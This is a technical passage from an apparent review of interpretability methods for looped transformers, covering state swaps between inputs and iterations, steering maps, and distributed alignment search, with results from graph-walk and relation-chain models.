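Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the model uses its staircase, and they mention the different-cycle result as a caveat. The caveat seems large, because the network mostly failed the only test that could have shown it continuing from an intermediate node. Still, a network that works step by step could also fail this test, for at least three reasons.

One possibility is that the target assumes the wrong schedule. The composed node matches the source's answer from iteration 6 onward, which suggests that the target counts one source hop per iteration. But on four-hop questions, probes on copies 43 and 44 first detected hops 1, 2 and 3 after iterations 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and the answer after iteration 5. A network on this schedule is one hop behind, so even if it combined the two walks perfectly, it would end at a different node from the target.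 Copy 42, the only copy that scored above chance, had caught up by iteration 4 on the same questions. This evidence is suggestive at best, but scoring the same outputs against several schedules would be an easy check.

The copied state may also record its place in the cycle in a way that works only with the source's prompt. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, so a network could store "the ninth edge in the list" where we expect "node 11". The copied state would then point to the right edge if both prompts have the same list, but to an unrelated edge if the lists differ. A source with the same cycle listed in a different order would test this.

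Wu and colleagues have evidence that a network can start a lookup in one run and complete it on another run's edges. An attention head first computes weights that determine which positions it reads, then combines the content of those positions into an output. Wu and colleagues copied either the weights or the output from a source run into a base run on a different graph with matching token positions. Suppose the source run is at node C, and its graph has an edge from C to D. The base run is at node A, and its graph has edges from A to B and from C to E. With the source's weights, the base run should look up C in its own graph and answer E, which it did in 77.8% of cases. The source's output already contains the result of the lookup, and copying it gave D in 80.9% of cases. The researchers had steered these runs to advance by one edge, in models they selected for their mixed speeds.

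A network can also represent the same value differently in different contexts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this in language models that answer two-hop questions. The experiment replaced the state for the linking entity with a state for the same entity from another context, which should leave the answer unchanged. Early in training, the model rarely gave the original answer after the swap, but it did so more often as it learned to generalize. A failed swap may therefore mean that the two runs represent the same value differently.

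Finally, the two copied positions may hold only part of the walk. If other positions hold partial results about the base's cycle, the later iterations would combine those results with the copied state, and none of the simple schedules would predict the outcome. None of this is evidence that the network composes the two walks. For most of these models, the claim that the walk advances hop by hop is still based on probes.

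### Applying the base's relation to the source's entity

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) had already used a version of the composed-answer test on ordinary transformers. The source question applies relation $r_1$ and then $r_2$ to an entity $e_1$, and the base question applies $r_6$ and then $r_7$ to $e_5$. After the intermediate state is swapped, the test counts only $r_7(r_1(e_1))$ as a success, an output that neither question would produce on its own.

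Liang and colleagues ran this kind of test on looped transformers that follow chains of relations between entities. They trained two models, each with a three-layer block, on chains of at most 11 relations. The matched-recurrence model, MR-Loop, re-injects the input and runs one iteration per input token, excluding the final [EQ] marker, where it gives its answer. The decoupled-recurrence model, DR-Loop, does not re-inject the input. In training, it ran for a random number of iterations between two and eight, regardless of chain length, and it gives its answer at a padding position after the last relation. The models also differ in normalization and other details, so differences in their behavior can't be attributed to re-injection alone.

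In MR-Loop, the logit lens at [EQ] recovered the correct entity after each iteration, while at the nearby relation positions it almost never did. This suggests that [EQ] holds the current entity and that each iteration applies the next relation to it. To test this, Liang and colleagues paired each chain with a different one and replaced only the [EQ] vector, just before a single iteration. The relation positions kept the base's states. For hop $k$, the counterfactual target is

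$$r_k^{\text{base}}\big(e_{k-1}^{\text{source}}\big),$$

the base's next relation applied to the source's current entity. They read the prediction at [EQ] immediately after that iteration and scored only the pairs in which the target differed from the base's own next entity.

On chains of 19 relations, the prediction matched the target in 100% of cases at hop 5, 93.8% at hop 11 and 95.2% at hop 14. Hop 14 lies beyond the longest chain in training, and the model's accuracy there without the swap was 93.8%, so the swap caused essentially no loss of accuracy. At all three hops, the base's next entity never appeared in the scored cases, and the attention head that selects relations still pointed, on average, to the base's next relation.

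This is strong evidence that one iteration of MR-Loop performs one step. [EQ] comes last, so its state can depend on the whole chain and could contain later entities or the final answer. But a state from the source run couldn't contain the result of a relation that occurs only in the base, so the network must have applied that relation after the swap. Liang and colleagues read the result after one iteration, so later iterations don't affect the test.

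MR-Loop may have passed where the models of Sesodia and colleagues failed because its task makes swaps easier. The prompt names the relations, but the network's weights store which entity each relation leads to, so these facts are the same for source and base. The network therefore doesn't need to represent an entity by its place in a list. Swaps across iterations also indicate that the relation positions, not [EQ], determine which relation comes next, so a swap at [EQ] can change the entity without changing the order in which relations are applied.

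### Swaps at a moving position

In DR-Loop the current entity moves along the sequence, so the position to swap changes from hop to hop. Liang and colleagues ran the test on 64 chains of 14 relations. Each source run had the same relations as its base run but a different starting entity. Because each relation is one-to-one, the two runs have different entities at every hop, so no pairs were ambiguous and none had to be discarded.

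The experiments replaced a position's state at every iteration from a chosen one to the last. When they replaced position 5 from the third iteration onward, position 6 gave the source's sixth entity as its top prediction in 90.6% of cases, and position 14 gave the source's fourteenth in 71.9%. The final answer was the source's in 73.4% of cases and the base's in 12.5%. Without a swap, the model answers 85.9% of these chains correctly. Replacing position 12 from the eighth iteration onward made position 13 predict the source's entity in 56.25% of cases.

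Shared relations would have made this a weak test at [EQ]. But position 5 cannot receive information from later positions, so its state cannot contain the sixth entity. The network must combine the copied state with the sixth relation to produce that entity. The result at position 14 is harder to interpret because that position can receive information from position 5 both directly and through the positions between them.

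These swaps support the claim that the network passes an entity from one position to the next, but they do not establish which iteration performs each hop. Liang and colleagues started each replacement at the iteration after which the entity at that position first became readable. This was the third iteration for the fifth entity and the eighth for the twelfth, so the network makes more than one hop in some iterations. They then kept supplying the source's state in later iterations, so the swaps cannot be used to tell in which iteration the next position used it.

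To test whether the entity is the part of the state that matters, Liang and colleagues made another source whose earlier relations differed from the base's but led to the same twelfth entity. If the state at position 12 carries only that entity, this swap should change nothing. The correct entity at position 13 had a probability of 0.745 without a swap, 0.344 with the same-entity source, and 0.038 with a source that had a different entity. So the entity matters a great deal, but the swap also replaced something else that the next position depends on.

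The effect of a swap also depends on which position receives the state. Copying the source's position-12 state into position 11 of the base run gave the source's entity a probability of only 0.059 at position 13.

### What else a whole-state swap carries

A whole-state swap copies every number in the vectors it replaces. According to Liang and colleagues, these numbers can encode the entity, information about the rest of the prompt, and whether the state is in a form that the next iteration can use. The swap cannot reveal any of these that is the same in the base and source. In the six-hop experiments of Sesodia and colleagues, for example, both walks had the same number of hops, so if the state included a count of the hops remaining, copying it would have no visible effect. Using a source with a different number of hops would show whether the state carries this count along with the node.

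Liang and colleagues showed in MR-Loop that two states meant to represent the same entity can differ in whether the model can use them. They extended chains of 19 relations to 29, leaving the first 19 relations and their correct entities unchanged. At hops 12 to 19, the model named the correct next entity in 84.0% of cases on the short chains but only 5.5% on the long ones. Copying the [EQ] state from the short run into the long run before the same iteration raised accuracy on the long chains to 83.6%. Both states should have represented the same entity, so the swap repaired a damaged state. An experimenter who saw only the improvement might wrongly conclude that the short run had supplied a different value.

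Massoli and colleagues got a much cleaner result from a same-entity control on a looped transformer with a four-layer block and six iterations, which other researchers had trained on chains of stored facts and released. On ten-hop chains, they replaced the state at the furthest entity the network had reached with a state from a chain that reached the same entity through different relations. The network kept its original answer in 98.33% to 99.52% of cases, depending on the iteration. Almost nothing in the copied state depended on the route in this model.

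That result doesn't contradict the drop to 0.344 in DR-Loop. Massoli and colleagues replaced the state once, used only sources that had reached the same hop at the same iteration, and stayed within the chain lengths used in training. Liang and colleagues kept replacing the state, tested a hop beyond the training range, and measured the probability of the next entity, which can fall a long way before the final answer changes.

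In their main test, Massoli and colleagues used sources with a different current entity but the same remaining relations. They swapped either the whole vector or only the part along the directions their probes used to tell entities apart. These directions span 199 of the vector's 768 dimensions. As a control, they swapped a random part with the same number of dimensions, scaled to change the state by the same amount. The table shows how often each swap changed the final answer to the source's.

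| Swap before iteration | Hops completed | Whole vector | Entity directions only | Random directions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 98.4% | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 96.2% | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 84.3% | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 92.4% | 88.4% | 20.8% |

For swaps before iterations 2 to 4, the output head almost never produced the source's answer until the end of iteration 5, so the copied states did not simply contain a finished answer. The swaps also show that this network advances two or three hops in most iterations. One iteration after a swap, probes detected the source's next two entities in 81.3% to 97.9% of cases, and the third in 30.9% to 70.6%.

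Swapping only the entity directions has nearly the same effect as swapping the whole vector, with a gap of at most 5.2 percentage points. But these directions span 199 dimensions, a large part of the state, and could carry other information besides the entity.

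## Swapping states between iterations to find what each iteration does

Swapping states between inputs shows what a state contains, but not whether the block processes that content the same way at the sixth iteration as at the fourteenth. To test that, researchers keep the input fixed and take the source state from another iteration of the same run. Liang and colleagues call this a temporal state swap. If the block receives the state from iteration $t'$ at iteration $t$ and then performs the operation it normally performs at $t'$, the state determines the operation, and the block can perform it at either iteration.

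Copying the entire state would again test nothing, because a block that receives no iteration number continues from iteration $t'$. The experimenter has to copy only one part of the state and leave the rest unchanged.

The iterations must also come before the network's state settles, because many looped models reach a state that further iterations barely change. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the state has stopped changing, skipping iterations does no harm and any two iterations look identical, regardless of how the network reached its answer. They trained 64 small models on parity and on adding one to a binary number. In the 50 models that solved enough examples to test, skipping an iteration never made a solved example fail, even though the 64 models ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer inputs. A swap between two settled iterations would likewise succeed regardless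 of how the network reached its answer.

### Moving relation selection backward and forward

MR-Loop, the model that keeps the current entity at the final [EQ] marker, suits this test because its $k$-th iteration normally applies the $k$-th relation. For example, the sixth iteration computes $r_6(e_5)$. Liang and colleagues changed only the state at one relation's position and left the entity at [EQ] unchanged.

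The backward swap replaced the state of $r_5$ with its state from one iteration earlier, when the model was applying $r_5$. The sixth iteration then applied $r_5$ a second time and produced $r_5(e_5)$ in 58 of 58 scored cases. The forward swap replaced the state of $r_6$ with its state from a later iteration, after the model had used $r_6$. The model then skipped $r_6$ and produced $r_7(e_5)$, also in 58 of 58 cases. These chains had 11 relations, the most in any training chain. On chains of 19 relations, with the swaps made in the fourteenth iteration, the backward swap worked in 54 of 59 cases and the forward swap in 54 of 58. Without a swap, the model never produced any of these targets in the scored cases.

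The forward swaps used states from one to four iterations later, and each made the model skip exactly one relation. For example, the model normally applies $r_{10}$ in its tenth iteration, but swapping in the state of $r_6$ from that iteration still made it apply $r_7$. So the relation's state seems to act more like a mark that the relation has been used than like an iteration counter, and the model seems to apply the next unmarked relation.

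[EQ] does not appear to control which relation receives attention. When Liang and colleagues moved its state or its attention queries between iterations, attention went to the source iteration's relation in only 0.9% of cases. But when they froze every relation's state from the thirteenth iteration onward, attention stayed on relation 13 for the rest of the run.

Moving the selection forward also depends on attention between neighboring relations. Blocking attention from each relation after the eleventh to the one before it cut accuracy on later hops from 84.0% to 0.6%, while accuracy on earlier hops fell only from 97.9% to 94.0%.

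### A direction that marks a relation as used

If the mark is a separate part of the state, it should be possible to remove it without changing which relation the state represents. Liang and colleagues compared each relation's "live" state, from the iteration that applies it, with its "consumed" state two iterations later. They averaged the difference over relations 5 to 11 on 64 walks:

$$v = c\,\frac{\overline{h^{\text{live}} - h^{\text{consumed}}}}{\big\|\overline{h^{\text{live}} - h^{\text{consumed}}}\big\|},$$

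where $c$ is the average length of the individual differences. They computed one such vector for the input to the block and one for the output of each of its three layers, and intervened at all four places.

At relation 14, the unaltered model found the correct entity in 93.8% of cases. Replacing the live state with the consumed one reduced accuracy to 9.4%. Adding $v$ to the consumed state brought accuracy back to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%. At relation 17, the same swap reduced accuracy from 81.2% to 9.4%, and adding $v$ raised it to 85.9%. Subtracting $v$ from a live state caused the same failure as using a consumed one.

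The remaining 9.4% is probably coincidence. It equals 6 walks out of 64, and the forward-swap test excluded 6 of 64 walks because the skipped relation and the next one led to the same entity. A model that always skipped would therefore still score 9.4%.

The direction works at positions that were not used to estimate it, but Liang and colleagues tested it on the same 64 walks and compared it with only one random direction. They repeated the procedure in three more models, estimating a separate direction for each. In a second knowledge-graph model and a polynomial model with modulus 11, the direction again restored both attention and the answer. In a finite-state model, it moved attention, but the value decoded in that iteration was correct with or without it, so the experiment does not show that the direction affects the computation.

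The mark also weakens over long chains. The gap between live and consumed states along the early-hop direction stays near 28 through relation 15 and falls to 9.1 by relation 23. The model answers 1.6% of 29-relation chains correctly.

### Reusing a composition rule at later hops

DR-Loop stores each entity at its own position along the chain, so a reusable rule would be local, combining the entity at position $F$ with the relation at position $F+1$. To test this, Liang and colleagues copied the state for $e_2$ from position 2 to a later position $F$ and held it there for one iteration. If the rule is the same everywhere, position $F+1$ should then represent $r_{F+1}(e_2)$, an entity that does not normally appear in the walk.

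They used a fresh copy, taken just after the iteration that first made $e_2$ readable, and an aged copy from five iterations later. They also estimated a fresh-minus-aged direction at position 2 and added it to the aged copy. The table gives the peak average probability of each entity at position $F+1$. The last column is for $r_3(e_2)$, the entity that would follow if the copied state carried its own next relation with it. The model trained on at most 11 hops, so the rows with $F \geq 11$ test a hop beyond training.

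| $F$ | Aged copy | Fresh copy | Aged copy plus direction | $r_3(e_2)$, aged copy plus direction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.650 | 0.698 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.040 |
| 11 | 0.005 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 0.071 |
| 12 | 0.016 | 0.336 | 0.555 | 0.056 |
| 14 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.115 | 0.024 |

The relation at the receiving position determines the result up to about position 12, which is good evidence for a shared rule over that range. The effect fades at later positions. More surprisingly, the output head still reads $e_2$ from the aged copies in 96.9% of cases, yet the next hop almost never uses them until the added direction repairs them.

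The receiving position also has to be in a suitable state. When Liang and colleagues reset it to its state before the first iteration, the probability for $F = 5$ fell from 0.650 to 0.057, although the output head could decode the relation from that early state almost perfectly. Timing matters too, since giving position 13 its own state just one iteration early cut the peak probability of the fourteenth entity from 0.777 to 0.040.

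In the Mealy-machine models of Zhou and colleagues, the problem is that the state is too new. They froze each position from the iteration at which its answer normally first appears. In models that otherwise retain their answers well, this reduced accuracy on the last symbol from 100% to about 4% to 6%, while freezing each position four iterations later did no harm. A released maze-solving network solved none of 32 mazes with the early freeze and all of them with the later one. Zhou and colleagues' swaps between inputs had succeeded at that same early iteration, probably because the copied vector could keep changing afterward. A failed swap between iterations may therefore have moved the right value in a form that the receiving iteration can't use.

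### Training sets the distance covered per iteration

These tests assume that we know roughly how much an iteration does. Zhang and colleagues, who found that training sets the number of positions solved per iteration, $v$, give the relation as

$$v \approx \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{train}}},$$

the length of the training sequences divided by the number of iterations allowed for them. Across 23 models whose required speeds spanned a factor of eight, $v$ grew as the required speed to the power 0.98. The rule has limits at the fast end. On products in a group of 60 permutations, models reached 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90 positions per iteration when they needed 0.5, 1 and 2, but only about 2.5 when they needed 4. The graph walkers of Sesodia and colleagues also made fewer hops per iteration when they had more iterations.

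Further training can change how many positions a working model solves per iteration. Zhang and colleagues took models that solved one position per iteration and continued training them with fewer iterations. The models then solved 2.0 positions per iteration on the 60-permutation group and 2.4 on permutations of four objects. Retraining a fast model with more iterations slowed it from 2.4 to 1.2. On the harder group, only 8 of 22 models trained from scratch with one iteration per position learned the task, while all four retrained models did. This suggests that the models keep what they have learned about multiplying permutations and change how much multiplying they do per iteration, although a high success rate is indirect evidence.

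One experiment tested whether the moving boundary between solved and unsolved positions is real by replacing the state at one position and iteration and recording which answers changed. Replacing a state changed the answers at later positions that were still unsolved but not at those already solved, and the boundary moved at the measured speed. Answers at earlier positions never changed, but the architecture probably guaranteed this. The models have no position encodings, so they could not have learned the order of the tokens unless each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions.

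The same experiments showed that a swap can fail even when the model has computed and stored the values being swapped. Zhang and colleagues copied the solved part of one input's state into a run on another input. A model for permutations of four objects kept the copied answers at 97% to 100% of positions, but a model for the 60-permutation group repaired the altered values and returned to its own input's answers at 99% of positions.

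### Steering a frozen block

Wu and colleagues changed the distance covered per iteration without retraining the block. They began with the graph walkers whose predicted node advanced one or two edges at a time. The one-edge and two-edge patterns mostly come from separately trained copies rather than from different walks in the same copy. Of twelve copies with eight iterations for eight edges, five advanced one edge per iteration, and two advanced two edges per iteration and then held the answer. The other five were irregular. In one of them, the predicted node jumped seven edges in a single iteration.

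They then froze a six-iteration copy that mixed one-edge and two-edge advances and trained the linear maps described earlier, which make an extra iteration move one or two edges past the answer. Each map has the form

$$J(h) = h(D + AB) + b,$$

where $D$ is diagonal and $AB$ has rank 48, and acts on each position's vector separately. Because $J$ can't move information between positions, it can't look up an edge itself. The frozen block has to do that, and it did so on graphs that neither the block nor the map had seen in training.

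The control fades when a map is applied repeatedly. Applying the one-edge map before each of several iterations gave 99.6% accuracy after the first, 93.6% after the second, 57.9% after the third and 20.5% after the fourth. Accuracy with the two-edge map fell from 98.0% to 68.1% to 23.4%. By the eighth iteration, both were near 10%, about the rate for guessing among ten nodes. The order of the maps also matters. Applying the one-edge map and then the two-edge map reached the right node in 65% of cases, compared with 75% for the reverse order.

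Wu and colleagues repeated the two-iteration test on four more copies. The table shows the results alongside the copies' own behavior, measured as the change in the most common prediction, counted around a ten-node cycle.

| Copy | Edges advanced in iterations 2 to 6, no map | One-edge map twice | Two-edge map twice |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 22.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 2, 8, 0, 7, 1 | 83.2% | 28.8% |
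| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 17.7% | 84.6% |
| 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 93.6% | 68.0% |
| 7 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 19.8% | 91.7% |

The three copies that normally move two edges at a time could repeat a two-edge move well and a one-edge move badly. Copy 6, which makes both kinds of move, could repeat either reasonably well. Copy 4 is hard to classify because its predictions change erratically.

### Whether the map selects an operation or creates one

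Wu and colleagues conclude that the map selects among computations the block has already learned. The table above is consistent with this, as are the five matched pairs of models they trained with and without a loss on each intermediate node. With a one-edge map, the models with the extra loss reached the target in every case, and those without it in 66.5% of cases. With a two-edge map, the models with the extra loss did worse, reaching the target in 13.2% of cases, compared with 50.5% for those without it.

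The same experiment also included maps fitted to keep the answer at the current node, and their success counts against a strict version of the claim. The models that had to name each successive node never held their answer in ordinary runs, yet these maps worked in 100% of cases. The map may have restored the previous node, so that an ordinary one-edge advance led back to the current one, or it may have strengthened the current answer until the block's update could not change it. Neither would require a learned "hold" operation. So a map's success doesn't prove that the model had learned the operation, and a map may fail just because it is too simple or poorly fitted.

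A second comparison used the looped language model Ouro. The prompt lists 24 words, and each step deletes the leftmost neighboring pair of antonyms. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy to name, after four iterations, the pair removed at whichever of the first four deletions was requested. They fine-tuned another to name the removed pairs in order, one after each iteration. Then they froze both copies and fitted a map for each on the first eight deletions. On deletions five to eight, the first copy with its map answered 251 of 256 questions correctly, and the second with its map answered 20.

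The second copy's fine-tuning prompts always asked for four deletions, so it never had to learn to use the requested number. This could explain much of its failure. The comparison also used only one copy and one map per training method.

A weaker claim survives, that the block does the lookup and its training strongly affects which moves a simple map can bring about. In some cases the map may mainly keep the state usable. Wu and colleagues trained a small model to compose up to three relations, then fitted a map to apply between iterations. The map raised accuracy from 2.5% to 99.9% on chains of 4 to 16 relations, lengths its training had covered. Its effect resembles that of the direction that made DR-Loop's aged states usable again, and in both cases the frozen block does the relation lookup.

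### Attention patterns and the choice of operation

The maps change the state, and the block must then turn that change into a different move. Wu and colleagues ran a graph model twice on the same input, once with the one-edge map and once with the two-edge map, and swapped only the second layer's attention patterns, the weights that determine which positions it reads. Putting the two-edge run's patterns into the one-edge run raised the share of two-edge answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-edge answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These are averages over three copies of the model, chosen because they mixed both kinds of move. The patterns don't account for the entire effect.

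Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on Ouro-2.6B with a text version of the graph walk, in which ten people pass a letter along and the model must say who holds it after a given number of transfers. They fine-tuned the model on problems with up to four transfers, then fitted a map on problems with up to eight. Ouro had only four iterations, so it had to cover an average of two transfers per iteration on the eight-transfer problems.

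They also repeated the earlier comparison of attention patterns with head outputs on two text prompts. In the source prompt, the letter reaches person C after seven transfers and then goes to D. In the base prompt, a letter from the same starting person also reaches C after seven transfers, but C passes it to E. The base question asks about a different starting person. Copying the source's attention patterns for sixteen heads in the fourth iteration into the base run produced E in 71.1% of cases. Copying those heads' outputs produced D in 93.8%. As in the graph model, the patterns determine which record is read, and the base run supplies its content.

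Copying patterns from a run with the map into a run without it gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 for the full map and none without intervention. Copying patterns from the second iteration into the fourth also gave no correct answers. This failed temporal swap isn't evidence that the two iterations perform different operations, because a model that repeats one lookup would also read an earlier person's record in its second iteration.

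Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, ran a more direct temporal swap on Ouro without fine-tuning it. Their prompts give facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then ask which color is in Bob's box. They selected questions that the model answered incorrectly after the first iteration but correctly after the third. At the last position, they replaced the first iteration's attention queries, the vectors each head compares with keys to compute its attention weights, with those from the third iteration of the same run. This corrected 89.8% of the answers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 96.9% in the 2.6-billion-parameter model. Queries from another question corrected 23.7% and 20.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four colors.

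So the first iteration can already perform the second lookup if it has suitable queries. Mu and Wang also took queries from a prompt in which the same person has a different box. The most common answer was the color that the base prompt gives for the source's box (45.0% and 48.0%). The source's own answer appeared only 13.3% and 8.2% of the time, so the queries mostly don't contain a finished answer. But in the larger model, about a third of answers came from the same line position as the source's answer, which suggests that some queries point to a place in the text.

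This swap supplies a separate late query to every head in every layer, so it doesn't show in which iteration the model computes which box Bob has. On natural questions, the effect was smaller in the larger model and absent in the smaller one.

### What "the same step" can mean

If the state may contain an instruction as well as data, the claim that every iteration performs the same step can become empty. Take any list of unrelated operations $g_1, \dots, g_R$. We can always write them as one rule,

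$$f(x, i) = (g_i(x),\ i+1),$$

by adding a counter $i$ to the state. Le and colleagues describe a 2023 construction that shows how far this can go: a looped transformer with fixed weights that runs whatever program its input contains. Each iteration executes an instruction, as a computer processor does, but knowing that tells us nothing about which program is running.

The claim has content only if it names the instruction and limits what it can do. For MR-Loop, let $U$ be the set of relations already used and $e$ the current entity. The rule is

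$$f(e, U) = \big(r_j(e),\ U \cup \{j\}\big), \qquad j = \min\{i : i \notin U\}.$$

In the sixth iteration, $U = \{1, \dots, 5\}$. The backward swap removes 5 from $U$, so the model applies $r_5$ again. The forward swap adds 6, so the model moves on to $r_7$, no matter how many iterations later the copied state comes from. A single rule predicts both results. Liang and colleagues could also change the entity without changing which relation the model selected. The iterations therefore perform the same step in a fairly strong sense, because each applies one relation and only the choice of relation varies. The rule also predicts that restoring $r_3$ to its live state would send the model back three relations, but the published swaps move the selection by only one.

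For the graph walkers of Wu and colleagues, the instruction has to include a distance $\ell$, with $f(v, \ell) = (\pi^{\ell}(v), \ell')$. One-edge and two-edge iterations then count as the same step only in the weaker sense that both follow the number of edges specified in the state. The rule also has to produce the next distance, $\ell'$, and leave the state in a form the next iteration can use. MR-Loop does this over chains longer than those it trained on, until its marks fade. The steered graph walkers need a new map before every iteration, and even then most of their one-edge moves fail by the fourth iteration.

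## Learning the subspace to swap with distributed alignment search

When a hidden state holds an instruction as well as data, a useful swap has to change one without changing the other. In MR-Loop, the instruction and data are at different token positions. But if a GRU keeps a count and a phase in one vector, the experimenter has to find the part of the vector that encodes each variable.

The simplest parts to swap are single neurons, the individual numbers in the vector. Grant and colleagues tested this on an LSTM with a 20-number state, in which two neurons visibly tracked the count. When they copied both neurons from a source run, the network's behavior matched the copied count in only 39.9% of cases, and its errors followed no consistent pattern. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables, so a neuron that correlates with the count may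 carry only part of it.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find the part of the network's state to swap. DAS searches for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A few directions span a subspace, and a distributed interchange intervention swaps only the part of the state that lies in that subspace.

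### A perfect alignment hidden by a rotation

Geiger and colleagues show why directions matter with a network of two hidden neurons that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

The network answers "true" if $O$ is positive, and it is right on all four inputs.

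| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $O$ | Answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The high-level model stores the inputs as $V_1$ and $V_2$ and outputs "true" if both are 1. Suppose we align $V_1$ with the first neuron and $V_2$ with the second, then swap $V_1$ using (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. In the high-level model, both variables are now 1, so the counterfactual target is "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94, which gives $O = -0.26$ and the answer "false".

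Swapping the first neuron fails on only this one of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The alignment is wrong, yet its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 15/16, or 94%.

Now rotate the hidden state by −20 degrees before the swap:

$$y_1 = h_1\cos 20^\circ + h_2\sin 20^\circ = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -h_1\sin 20^\circ + h_2\cos 20^\circ = x_2.$$

Each rotated coordinate holds exactly one input. Replacing the base's $y_1$ with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$. The network then outputs "true", which is correct. The output is also correct for every other pair, because the swapped state is always one that the network reaches on an ordinary input. So the high-level model describes this network perfectly, but we would have rejected that model if we had tested neurons one at a time.

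### Learning the rotation

In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance, and a state with hundreds of neurons has far too many possible rotations to try one by one. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation matrix $R$ and improves it by repeating these steps over many pairs of inputs:

1. Run the network on the base and source inputs and record the states $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen site.
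2. Rotate both states by multiplying them by $R$.
3. Replace $k$ chosen coordinates of the rotated base state with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the counterfactual target, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the target more probable.

Steps 2 to 4 use the altered state

$$\tilde h = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ R h_b + m\circ R h_s\big),$$

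where $m$ has a 1 for each coordinate to replace and a 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. With several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates, and each block can come from a different source. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{(x_b,\,x_s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}(x_b;\ h \leftarrow \tilde h),\ y^*(x_b, x_s)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network $\mathcal{N}$ gives to the target $y^*$.

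In the six-node example with the source on cycle $Q$, the hypothesis of one hop per iteration predicts node 5 for a swap after iteration 2. Training would adjust $R$ to make node 5 more probable for this pair, and do the same for the targets of thousands of other pairs. The gradient passes back through the remaining iterations to $R$, but training changes only $R$ and not the network's weights, so DAS can only find responses the network can already produce.

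For a single variable, the full rotation contains more than the swap needs. If the columns of a matrix $W$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the altered state is

$$\tilde h = h_b + WW^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this narrower form, in which DAS learns a matrix with $k$ columns. For a state of 4,096 numbers, a full rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a matrix with 64 columns has about 262,000.

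The choice of pairs matters as much here as for a whole-state swap. Chang and colleagues score two kinds of pairs separately. In sensitivity pairs, the variable differs between base and source, so the swap should change its value. In invariance pairs, the variable has the same value in both, so the swap should not change the answer, and a subspace that also carries other information tends to fail. The score also has to come from pairs that DAS did not train on. Even then, a high score needs further checks, because DAS can raise IIA somewhat in a large enough untrained network and can find directions that the network doesn't normally use.

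### Hierarchical equality, with and without rotation

The first real test of DAS was hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, $w, x, y, z$, and the answer is "true" if $w = x$ and $y = z$ both hold or both fail, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a small, non-recurrent three-layer network to solve the task perfectly. They then compared three high-level models that all give the right answers. The first computes both equalities before combining them, the second has a variable for the left equality only, and the third stores only the first object and does all the computation at the end.

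They also aligned variables with neurons directly, either by a brute-force search over groups of adjacent neurons or by taking the set of neurons closest to the rotation that DAS had found. The table gives IIA at the first layer, where guessing would score 0.50. The DAS ranges cover different network and subspace sizes.

| Variables in the high-level model | DAS | Brute-force search | Neurons closest to the DAS rotation |
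|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both equalities | 0.88–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

DAS supports the first model and rejects the third. It can't distinguish the first from the second, and it shouldn't, since a network that stores both equalities also stores the left one. At the second layer, the score for both equalities drops to between 0.51 and 0.67, so the result depends on the site as well as the rotation.

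These scores come from the pairs that DAS trained on, and from the best of three training runs. But Chang and colleagues later repeated the task with ten networks and separate test pairs, and DAS still averaged 0.997.

However, their results weaken the case against neurons, because their own method, PLOT, reached 0.993 by selecting individual neurons without a rotation. PLOT's operation is slightly different, since it moves each chosen neuron toward the source's value by a tuned amount, and the networks and test pairs were also different. Still, the 0.60 from brute-force search probably reflects the limits of groups of adjacent neurons more than the limits of neurons in general. A rotation has the advantage of working whether or not the variable lines up with neurons.

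### Splitting a variable that DAS has found

A perfect score can leave open what the subspace contains. A subspace that behaves like "$w$ equals $x$" might hold the result of the comparison, or it might hold both objects, which a later layer then compares. Swapping the whole subspace has the same effect in either case.

To tell these apart, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace it had found, searching for a smaller part that holds only the first object. In the hierarchical equality network, the second rotation scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing. The network seems to have computed the equality and kept only the result.

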